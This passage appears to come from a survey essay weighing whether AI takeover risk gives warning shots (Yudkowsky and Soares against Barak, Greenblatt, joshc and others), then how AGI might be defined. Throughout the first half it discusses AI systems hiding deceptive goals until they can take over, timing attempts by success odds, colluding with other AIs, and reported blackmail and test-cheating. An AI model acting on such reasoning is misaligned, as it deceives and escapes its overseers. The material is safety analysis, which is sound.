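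Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how AI minds work could get around the problem. Researchers could then read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, or build a simulation that put it in the same state as a real opportunity would. But nobody could check the theory against a real opportunity without giving an AI one. An AI's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes more capable, and if AIs design their own successors, the successors may work differently inside. Any inference from weaker AIs to stronger ones therefore relies on an untested theory of how minds change in between.

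They compare this to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries. In their story, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing a delivery to another star and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws and have extensive evidence for them, but the delivery would still fail because the laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings beforehand would be small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. To prevent the failure, a regulator would have had to stop the launch because of an anomaly that small.

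The example is a good one, but it also supports the opposing view, because the error in Newton's laws grows gradually with speed. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a hundred million. At a tenth of the speed of light it is wrong by about 0.8%, and at nine-tenths it gives less than a third of the true value. Engineers who could send out probes at gradually increasing speeds would notice the error long before it ruined a delivery. The scientists in the story fail because they have to go straight from slow speeds to very fast ones. Barak disputes that AI developers are in the same position.

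Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers sometimes succeed on a first try, as with some space probes, when they have robust tools and strong theories, but that AI research has neither. Their argument shows that developers will have to rely on an inference they cannot test directly. It doesn't establish how likely that inference is to fail, and they chose the examples of Bob and Newton to make failure look likely.

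### A sequence of models

Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, calls the book's view too binary. He points out that AI abilities have so far grown exponentially but continuously, and that AI's strengths do not match human ones, so different skills will pass the human level at different times. He pictures a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before, with companies giving each model more autonomy and more important work. In this picture, AGI does not arrive at any single point, and there is no one day on which everything has to work, because the models are already out in the world.

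He also extends the story of Bob to the many generations of Bobs there would be in reality. Early ones do short coding tasks, and later ones do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a senior one who manages other Bobs. A later Bob might become the actual mayor of a town and then govern a province. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until someone put one in charge of the world. They would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else.

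According to Barak, this would require some model Mn to develop a tendency to act covertly for its own ends. The model would also have to care only about taking over the world, so that it would not act for any smaller gain, and to identify with future models, so that it would wait for a much later one to act. He finds this combination very unlikely. He expects any tendency to act covertly to grow or shrink gradually from one generation to the next, and to be visible well before AI reaches superintelligence. If laboratory tests miss it, he expects it to show up as real-world harm on a scale far short of killing everyone.

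Barak still thinks that AI could become riskier over time, and that people might see the failures and explain them away. In that case a catastrophe would follow many missed chances. He disagrees with the idea that there would be only one chance.

The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which blows up and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Barak answers that experience with AI so far does not suggest the world is like this. On its own, that answer is weak, because the lower rungs of such a ladder would also have gone well. His stronger point is that the ladder gives no sign that the top is near, whereas he expects AI failures to get bigger as models do. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weaker systems to misbehave, and they cite cases in which they have. So incidents like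 those of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, do not by themselves show who is right. The two views differ most about systems that are almost able to take over.

### The exchange between them

Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that continuous progress does not help in the way Barak thinks. He argued that developers have to generalise from failures they can observe and learn from to failures that would kill them, whether AI moves from one kind to the other smoothly or in a jump. He added that some audiences hear this as a claim about sudden progress however he words it.

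Barak answered that this assumes people can learn nothing useful from failures that don't kill everyone. There are many intermediate cases between a failure that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everyone. In computer security, for example, an AI might match a top expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the best-equipped governments. If the most powerful systems are scaled-up versions of today's, researchers can study which alignment methods keep working as models grow. He does not believe that a method will work one day and fail completely after one more training run.

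Another participant thought this misstated the book, which allows that people can learn a lot from simulations and laboratory tests. Rocket designers also learn a lot on the ground, but they cannot test everything about the launch there. He asked whether Barak meant that we could learn from success on problems A, B and C about a separate problem D, which is stopping an AI that really can take over. Barak said it was more like generalising from problems A1 through An to An+1.

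A method that has worked n times will probably work again if each problem is a slightly harder version of the last, but those successes count for less if the final problem contains something new. Even if Barak's description is right, at some step people can no longer recover from a failure, and the methods have to work the first time at that step. A later commenter noted that Barak seemed to accept this need to generalise and to be arguing that people would be able to meet it. That reading seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears.

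One critic of Yudkowsky accepted that the two conditions differ but said they might still be alike in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that the risk of failure is high in this case. A defender of the argument replied that the difference is obviously relevant, because an AI mostly has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it could succeed, but admitted having little more to offer than a difference in intuition.

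Some American appliances burn out in Australia because they run on 120 volts and Australian sockets supply 230. People can tell in advance which ones will fail because they know what each machine depends on, but nobody has a complete list of what alignment methods depend on. Participants in these discussions have suggested factors such as whether developers can catch an AI that only pretends to share their goals, whether the AI is smarter than every individual human, and whether the previous generation of AI wrote its code. If progress is gradual, most of these factors should change one at a time, which would give people a chance to study the effect of each. One possible exception is whether an AI would benefit from joining others in a revolt. That depends on how many others would join, so it could change for all the AIs at once.

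The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Barak's post, agreed that people can probably study deceptive AIs before they become dangerous, but thought it could easily go badly. In his example, every deceptive AI above ability level X can hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. The AIs are also allied, so one is content to wait for another to act. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods must work up to Y. An AI just below X is hard to catch, so if a new training method makes its deception undetectable, nobody can be sure whether the AI became honest or only got better at hiding. Greenblatt called the example relatively pessimistic but not implausible. Barak accepted that these cases are among the hardest to study, but still thought that work on current and upcoming models would produce useful insights, possibly including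 that the problem is getting worse.

Greenblatt's example suggests that the dispute depends on when AIs learn to hide reliably. If they learn long before they are able to take over, there could be a long period without warnings even though their ability rises smoothly. If they are still clumsy at hiding when they start to become dangerous, the growing failures Barak describes should appear.

How developers respond to the failures they see also matters. A company that finds its model deceiving users may be under pressure to keep selling it, and so apply only a partial fix. The deception then becomes rarer and harder to detect, but its cause remains. After several rounds of this, the record of observed failures would look like steady improvement. One commenter thought companies were already doing this. Barak's summary was that there will be many chances to get safety right, but that humanity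 is capable of wasting all of them.

### What would change their minds

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the other side's expectations. One commenter wanted models to have a failure rate close to zero on safety tests that are within their abilities. Such models would almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a whole codebase or set off a psychosis in a user. Companies say they will keep such problems under control, so the commenter wanted to see them do it now, while it is easier. The commenter also suggested that humans could completely understand how GPT-2 Small works. This is a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. Either result would considerably change the commenter's expectations, though probably not the overall conclusion. Another participant warned against the target of zero, because anything that lowered the measured failure rate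 would then look like progress, including better hiding of failures.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be fast. He does not expect an AI to scheme against the company that made it, take over its data centre, and get caught and shut down before some other AI succeeds. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn to control AIs that powerful.

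Barak said that new evidence over the next few years might favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Models might cross some threshold and begin to behave in a completely strategic way, or someone might discover how to increase intelligence without limit and without more computing power. He also said superintelligence might require a completely different approach from today's, in which case lessons from current models might not apply. But he thinks that possibility should also make people expect a longer wait and worry less about current development. A commenter objected that scaling and new ideas could both lead to superintelligence, and that a new idea could arrive at any time.

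These answers are more useful than most of the exchange because some of them name observable events. Kokotajlo's answer comes closest to an empirical safety criterion, though it concerns whether there will be warnings, not whether any system is safe. The commenter's near-zero failure rate is the easiest to measure but has the worst flaw, because a model that had learned to recognise tests could meet it without being safe.

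### Aligning each generation with the help of the last

If developers cannot test a method on a far more capable AI, they might build up to one in small steps, as *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (joshc, 2025) describes. In this proposal, developers train an AI to carry out research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, which is short enough for them to check that it follows instructions. They then ask it to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system builds the next one, and so on, so no AI has to align one vastly more capable than itself.

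The weaker AI has to be able to judge the stronger one's work. joshc suggests that several 12-month agents could jointly grade a single 24-month agent. They could also collect difficult forecasting questions from the past and withhold the answers, so that they only have to look up what the stronger agent has to work out. joshc argues that this does more than cut one large jump into smaller ones, because the work put into supervision grows with the ability being supervised.

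The commenter Vaniver replied that the plan assumes what it needs to show. Training can only reward what the supervisor can recognise as good. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because that was easier than holding it and the human graders could not tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce arguments that only appear to show an alignment plan will work. Vladimir Nesov, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 95% if superintelligence comes soon, said the remaining 5% came from arguments like joshc's.

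Even a small risk of failure at each step can also become large over a long chain of this kind. Suppose alignment survives each new generation with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it survives n generations is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.82 for 10 generations and 0.36 for 50. To have a 90% chance of preserving alignment through all 50, developers would need to reduce the failure rate per generation from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 475.

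The number of steps from weaker to stronger systems matters a lot. If each generation doubles the length of the tasks an AI can handle, as in joshc's example, that length grows from 12 months to about a thousand years in ten generations. Ten steps is far fewer than fifty, although companies might release several models per doubling, which would add steps.

The calculation also assumes that one failure ends everything, which Barak would reject for the early generations. Suppose people notice and repair nine failures out of ten before the next generation. The chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 2% to 0.2% per generation, and alignment survives 50 generations with probability 0.90. If they repair only half, the probability is 0.61. The most important question is therefore whether correction keeps working as AI improves. If people repair nine failures out of ten in the first 40 generations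 but none in the last 10, because those AIs can hide them, the probability is 0.75, and most of the risk is in the last 10 generations.

Failures may not be independent either, which can help or hurt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers' basic method is sound and never fails, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and has a one in five chance of failing at each step. The average chance of surviving a single step is still 0.98. But the chance of surviving 10 steps is now 0.91 and the chance of surviving 50 is 0.90, because nearly all the risk comes from having chosen a flawed method at the start. Early tests also become very informative, since 10 steps without a failure raise the probability that the method is sound from 90% to about 99%.

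This is close to Barak's view, and it holds only if a flawed method shows its flaws early. If the flaw appears only in AIs that can take over, ten generations without problems are no evidence about it, and the probability stays at 90%.

Deception creates a worse kind of correlation, because a deceptive AI causes both the failure of alignment and the failure to notice it. The calculation for repairs treated these failures as independent. Suppose half of all failures are deceptive and nobody catches them, while people still catch nine in ten of the rest. The chance of an unrepaired failure is then 1.1% per step, and the chance of surviving 50 generations falls from 0.90 to about 0.58. Adding more AIs to check a new model does not help if they share its flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about plans for several superintelligences to police one another, which would also have to work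 the first time.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. The 0.98 is only an example, and other values that look just as reasonable give anything from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The arithmetic shows that the result depends more on how well people can detect and repair failures than on the number of generations. The wide range of results fits joshc's conclusion that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%. He rejects the figure of more than 98% that he attributes to Yudkowsky.

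### Whether anything could refute the pessimistic view

If the only real test is an AI that can kill everyone, no earlier result can refute the prediction that it will. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence.

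Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anyone's friendly behaviour in this way. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence.

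The cookie example relies on a precedent that AGI lacks. It is implausible that a co-worker's cookie is poisoned because people have eaten a great many such cookies and almost none contained poison. Current chatbots do have a record by now, so the example works against a different claim, that they are probably planning murder.

S.K., who reprinted the essay on the forum LessWrong with replies inserted, argues that the missing plots prove little, because no current model could survive without humans or take over, and a model with nothing to gain from trying would have no reason to try. This is a fair reply, but if the theory predicts good behaviour from weak models just as well, that behaviour is not evidence for the theory either.

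Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in test scenarios, a model that regularly cheated at coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say such cases fit their theory that training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider all of this behavior distinctly human, since there are human blackmailers, cheats and antisemites. S.K. replies that almost no human would react as the chatbot did to instructions that only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and also mentions a model's strange fixation on spirals.

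This part of the argument cannot settle much, because neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. The distinction may not matter much either, since a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could also be dangerous. S.K. makes a related point by asking how easy it would have been to talk Germans out of Nazism.

Some defenders of the pessimistic view say that if their view can't be tested yet, neither can the optimistic one. In one analogy, two people watch a dog in a burning room. Both predict that the fire will spread, but one expects the dog to die and the other expects it to survive somehow. They expect the same observations until the end, so neither prediction about the dog can be tested before then. Their shared prediction that the fire will spread can be tested earlier, against the view that it will go out. Some pessimists say their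 own record is similar, because they predicted powerful general AI when many others did not.

Critics correctly answer that a theory can also be unfalsifiable because of what it claims. For example, "the sky is either green or not green" is true whatever color the sky is, so it tells us nothing, unlike "the sky is green", which is false but testable. The theory that AI will bring doom predicts a definite event, but it is hard to test because nobody would be left to record the result. It may still be correct, though great confidence in it should arouse suspicion.

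The charge therefore seems right about a figure such as 98%, but it doesn't justify dismissing the danger. If both sides expect the same observations until the end, those observations give nobody a reason to change their odds, and confidence has to come from theory. Nobody has tested the theory in this case, which is an objection Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise to other people's theories. But a confident prediction that alignment will carry over to superintelligence has the same weakness. Barak makes a milder version of the charge, that no progress in alignment could change Yudkowsky and Soares's view because all of it would come before superintelligence. His own prediction of growing, visible failures is easier to test, which counts in its favour.

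Barnett and colleagues also reject the division into before and after. They place Microsoft on a continuum between the powerless and the all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through this middle range too, and that people will be able to correct problems there. They make the same argument about genetically engineering smarter humans, which would take many generations and give people time to adjust. They add that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

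All of this supports the view that developers can learn a lot beforehand. The comparison with genetic engineering is less convincing, because human generations are decades apart while new AI models come out every few months. S.K. points to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has turned against it until its successor is already hostile. Such a story shows that gradual improvement can still end in a late surprise, but not that this is likely.

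### Gradual ability and the cost of failure

A numerical example from the discussion of Barak's post shows how a smooth rise can produce a sudden change. An AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI tries as soon as it believes the chance has reached 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and makes its attempt on day 23. A cautious company might persuade the AI that its chances are five points better than they are, which would bring the attempt forward to day 18. The company could then learn something from the attempt, but would run an 18% risk of losing everything. In reality, the company would not know the 23% threshold in advance, or whether the AI follows such a rule at all.

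Barak objected that the example treats AI as a single entity whose only goal is to take over. With many copies from several companies, some would get caught. If 100 copies act covertly and independently, each with a 5% chance of getting caught, the chance that none gets caught is about 0.6%. But copies of one model are likely to behave alike, so the assumption of independence is doubtful here as well.

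The number of warnings people get depends on how likely an AI is to succeed when it makes its attempt. One commenter suggested that an AI with only a 10% chance might still try, because it expects more powerful rivals to replace it soon. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and nobody learns from the failures, there will be an average of nine failed attempts before the first success. If AIs wait until they have a 95% chance, the average falls to about 0.05, so there would usually be no failed attempts. AI ability could rise along the same smooth curve in both cases.

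Barak is right that "takeover" covers very different things. An AI might control a company, a small country or a military network, and it could do more damage with each. It could do a lot of harm before anything irreversible happens, so the failures he expects could come first. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, liked the book's explanation of the basic risk but has a related reservation. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to the book, he expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives, which could affect whether everyone would die.

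Some processes have a threshold at which a small change in the cause abruptly changes the consequences. When each person with a disease infects 0.5 others on average, one case leads to a total of about 2. At 0.9 the total is about 10, and at 0.99 it is about 100. Just above 1, an outbreak can grow until too few people are left to infect. Yet a doctor examining individual patients could not tell the disease at 1.01 from the disease at 0.99. Similarly, a model that is only just able to take over may be almost identical to its predecessor in every test, so a gradual rise in ability could abruptly increase the harm a failure would do.

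## Whether there is a line between narrow AI and AGI

Whether any AGI has existed depends on what counts as one. Some researchers think a careful definition can separate narrow AI from AGI, while others prefer a series of levels. A few philosophers and computer scientists argue that AGI already exists. Several critics think "AGI" does not name a single property that a system could have or lack. If they are right, there is no line between narrow AI and AGI.

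### Fixing the line with a definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed definitions, counting an AI as an AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones that psychologists can test separately. The paper scores an AI on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and an AI must get all 100 points to count as an AGI. To test long-term memory storage, for example, someone might ask the AI to recall an address from earlier in the day.

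| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

With this definition, anyone can check whether a given system is an AGI. GPT-5 scored 57, so it was not one. Fixed criteria also stop people from making the definition stricter each time AI gains another skill. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but testers can apply the same method to its successors.

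The position of the line is still a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents a person who has mastered every area in the tests, a standard that many people with degrees would not meet. Nothing special happens between 99 and 100 points. A university's pass mark is also arbitrary, but it is useful because everyone knows where it is.

Even an exact line for AGI would not show where the danger starts. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can engineer and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, or one that can do all of AI research without people. A system could have one of those abilities and still score far below 100 on their AGI scale.

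### Levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI performance in *Levels of AGI*. Level 0 means no AI. An "emerging" system at Level 1 does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" system at Level 2 does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at Level 5 outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one, so a chess engine can count as a superhuman narrow system, while the chatbots of 2023 were only emerging general systems.

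This improves on a single line because it separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. But the levels grade only performance. Morris and colleagues kept two columns for breadth, narrow and general, and somebody still has to decide which one a system belongs in. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts their table and adds an intermediate column, as one would expect if breadth also comes in degrees.

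*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reduces the original levels to three. The first, "embryonic" AGI, covers the best systems of the time. Systems at the second can replace people in many tasks, and those at the third can improve themselves without human help. A Google paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), follows up on the original levels. It says that work on AGI still lacks empirical grounding, and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This is close to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

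More levels also mean more borders, and each border raises the same question as the original line.

### A thousand models

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of intellectual work, and a company builds a thousand models. Model 1 can only play chess. Each later model can do everything the previous one can, plus one more kind, so Model 1,000 can do all of them. Model 1 is clearly narrow and Model 1,000 is clearly general. It also seems that one extra skill, such as filling in customs forms, can't turn a narrow AI into a general one. But if so, Model 2 is narrow because Model 1 is, Model 3 is narrow because Model 2 is, and after 999 steps Model 1,000 is narrow too.

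Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version added grains of sand one at a time. It works on any vague term, meaning one with clear cases on both sides and borderline cases between them. It also works backwards, because if losing one skill can't make a general AI narrow, then Model 1 is general. The same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, so the premise that one skill never makes a difference can't be completely true. Philosophers disagree about how it fails.

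Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), defends the view that vague terms have exact boundaries. In a series of models, each slightly more capable than the one before, Model 412 might be the last narrow AI and Model 413 the first general one. The way people use the term "AGI" fixes the line, but nobody can find out where it is. A tiny difference in usage would have moved it without anyone noticing, so a correct guess would be luck. This view keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. But it is hard to see how usage could pick out 412 instead of 411, especially for a term as new and disputed as AGI.

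Kit Fine suggested in 1975 that a vague word has a range of acceptable lines. Suppose the acceptable lines between narrow and general AI fall anywhere from Model 300 to Model 700. Model 200 is narrow on every acceptable line and Model 800 is general on every one, so both descriptions are true. Model 500 is narrow on some lines and general on others, so "Model 500 is general" is neither true nor false. The premise about one extra skill is false, because every acceptable line has a last narrow model, though a different one each time. Critics find it odd that "some model is the last narrow one" can be true when it is not true of any particular model. The range also has exact ends, so someone can ask why it starts at 300 and not 299.

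Other philosophers and logicians use degrees of truth. "Model n is general" could be true to degree (n−1)/999, which is 0 for Model 1, about 0.5 for Model 500 and 1 for Model 1,000. In a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed, an if-then statement falls short of complete truth only by the amount that its second part is less true than its first. "If Model 500 is narrow, Model 501 is narrow" is therefore true to degree 998/999, or about 0.999. Each step looks fine, but the argument takes 999 of them and can lose 1/999 at each, enough to go from complete truth to complete falsehood. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows where such precise degrees would come from.

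All of these theories agree that Model 1 is narrow and Model 1,000 is general, and none of them accepts the premise as completely true. So failing to find a boundary is no reason to think the ends are alike. People make the sorites mistake when they say AGI would be nothing new because it differs from today's AI only by degree. It is also a mistake to infer from the large difference between the ends that AGI must arrive on a particular day.

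A company could make the same mistake about safety. If Model 500 was safe to release, it is reasonable to infer that Model 501, which is almost identical, is probably safe too. But a company that repeated this inference 499 more times without new evidence would be relying on Model 500's record to release Model 1,000, which can do twice as many kinds of work. On a continuum, evidence from one model gets weaker as later models differ more from it, and it can become almost worthless even though there is no line at which it stops applying.

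### Uneven abilities

The thousand models are easy to put in order because each can do everything the previous one could. Real AI systems have uneven abilities, with superhuman scores on some tasks and poor scores on others. Suppose System A scores 100 in mathematics, 100 in writing and 20 in memory, while System B scores 70 in all three. A has the higher average, 73 to 70, but its lowest score is 20, while B's is 70. More testing would not settle which system is more general, because the answer depends on how the scores are combined.

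Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because a high score in one area can hide a complete failure in another. The paper uses a family of averages with an adjustable number p. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. System B overtakes System A once p drops below about 0.74. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 below use Fourati's calculations, which start from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current figure from Hendrycks and colleagues.

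| Rule | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 73 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 58 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 43 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati recommends averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. The paper's evidence that this is the better measure is weak. Fourati points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, but those percentages measure something else. Some of the numbers also depend on how scores of 0 are handled. A true geometric mean is 0 whenever any score is 0, and GPT-5 scores 0 for storing memories. Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16 by replacing the 0 with a very small number, and a number a thousand times smaller would have given 8.

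The objection to the ordinary average is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept it. They warn that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also think that developers' workarounds for weaknesses, which they call "contortions," make AI look more general than it is. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of past events each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up.

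Counting only the lowest score is too strict. A blind mathematician would get no points for visual processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The equal weights are also open to question, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44.

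Some comparisons do not depend on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so its total is higher under any weighting that counts every ability. Current AI and humans are each better at some things, so comparing them overall does depend on the weights. The claim that AI is approaching the human level therefore rests on both test scores and a judgement about which abilities matter.

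Uneven profiles also limit what we can learn from today's systems about later ones. A model that forgets everything between sessions, apart from notes it keeps in files, cannot learn from months of dealing with the same people. Years of safe use of such models would be little evidence of how a model with a lasting memory would treat those people. The same record might be very informative about abilities the two models share, such as writing code. So it may be better to look for precedents one ability at a time than to ask whether current AI is a precedent for AGI.

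### Whether AI has already crossed the line

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* that large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. The quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* show that they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. The theories of vagueness support them on this point.

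They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they do not think it requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a mind that works like a human's, or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires reading, writing and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They hold that the leading models meet the lower two. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

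Their best argument is that it seems biased to ask a machine for still more evidence of general intelligence when it has already provided more than people ask of each other. People credit each other with general intelligence after a conversation and some evidence of competence, without looking inside anyone's head.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that considering how something produces its answers is not bias. In principle, a huge table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the table's size does not affect Maudlin's point that good answers do not prove intelligence.

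In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus make a similar argument with real examples. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do it with photographs they had never seen. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, and the models tended not to.

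This matters for safety however one defines "intelligence". Two systems that produce the same answers in different ways may behave differently in a situation nobody has tested, so how a system works affects how far its record can serve as a precedent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI. They say it originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and that people later redefined it in terms of test scores or economic value. Gubrud's 1997 definition complicates this history because it already mentioned industrial and military work.

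Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a shift in the definition. Chen and colleagues start by requiring the ability to do almost everything humans can do, but when critics say that AI has no body, they reply that requiring one is a bias towards humans. That reply fits poorly with a definition that takes humans as the standard. They could fix this by leaving physical skills out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

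Will Conner thinks Chen and colleagues treat autonomy too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in new situations. They answer that an oracle that speaks only when asked a question could still be intelligent. They may be right about intelligence, but an AI that only answers questions poses different risks from one that acts by itself. Even if both count as AGI, a safe record for one would be weak evidence that the other is safe.

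*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an earlier essay in Noema, compares current models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but it was already general-purpose because people could program it for different kinds of calculation. The essay argues that current AI models are likewise already general, and that later models will only improve on them.

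Computing has a clear line between machines that can, given enough memory and time, run every program that any other computer can run and machines that cannot. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s made that distinction exact. A slow computer that meets this standard can eventually do whatever a fast one can. Nobody has proved anything similar about intelligence. No known set of basic abilities would let a weak AI do everything a strong one can, given more time.

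Even if Chen and colleagues are right, changing the label would not add any evidence about how current models behave. It would be just as hard to tell whether the existing evidence applies to much more capable systems.

### Whether AGI is one thing

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) challenges the question that Chen and colleagues ask. It argues that human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. It adds that twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as a single thing.

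Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a mathematical argument. Majumdar argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power, time and outside help the system may use. Suppose an AI succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 10% of household repairs. Its overall success rate is 86.5% if nine tasks in ten are office work, but 52.5% if half are repairs. With a pass mark of 80%, the same AI would be general in the first setting but not in the second.

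Majumdar thinks terms such as "human-level" do not draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, because people differ greatly from one another and are all adapted to a particular range of tasks. Defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem also fails, because some problems are unsolvable by any computer program. If the definition excludes those problems, what counts as AGI depends entirely on which problems it keeps.

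Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can change the average success rate by at most one percentage point, so only a system already close to the pass mark could lose its status. But slightly changing every task, such as by rewording it, might make a brittle system fail at all of them.

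Majumdar's conclusion that general claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" seems too strong. Whether a car is safe also depends on the roads, the weather and the driver, yet people understand the claim because they assume a typical mix of these. Claims about AGI can similarly assume the ordinary work of educated people, which gives them a meaning even though many borderline cases remain.

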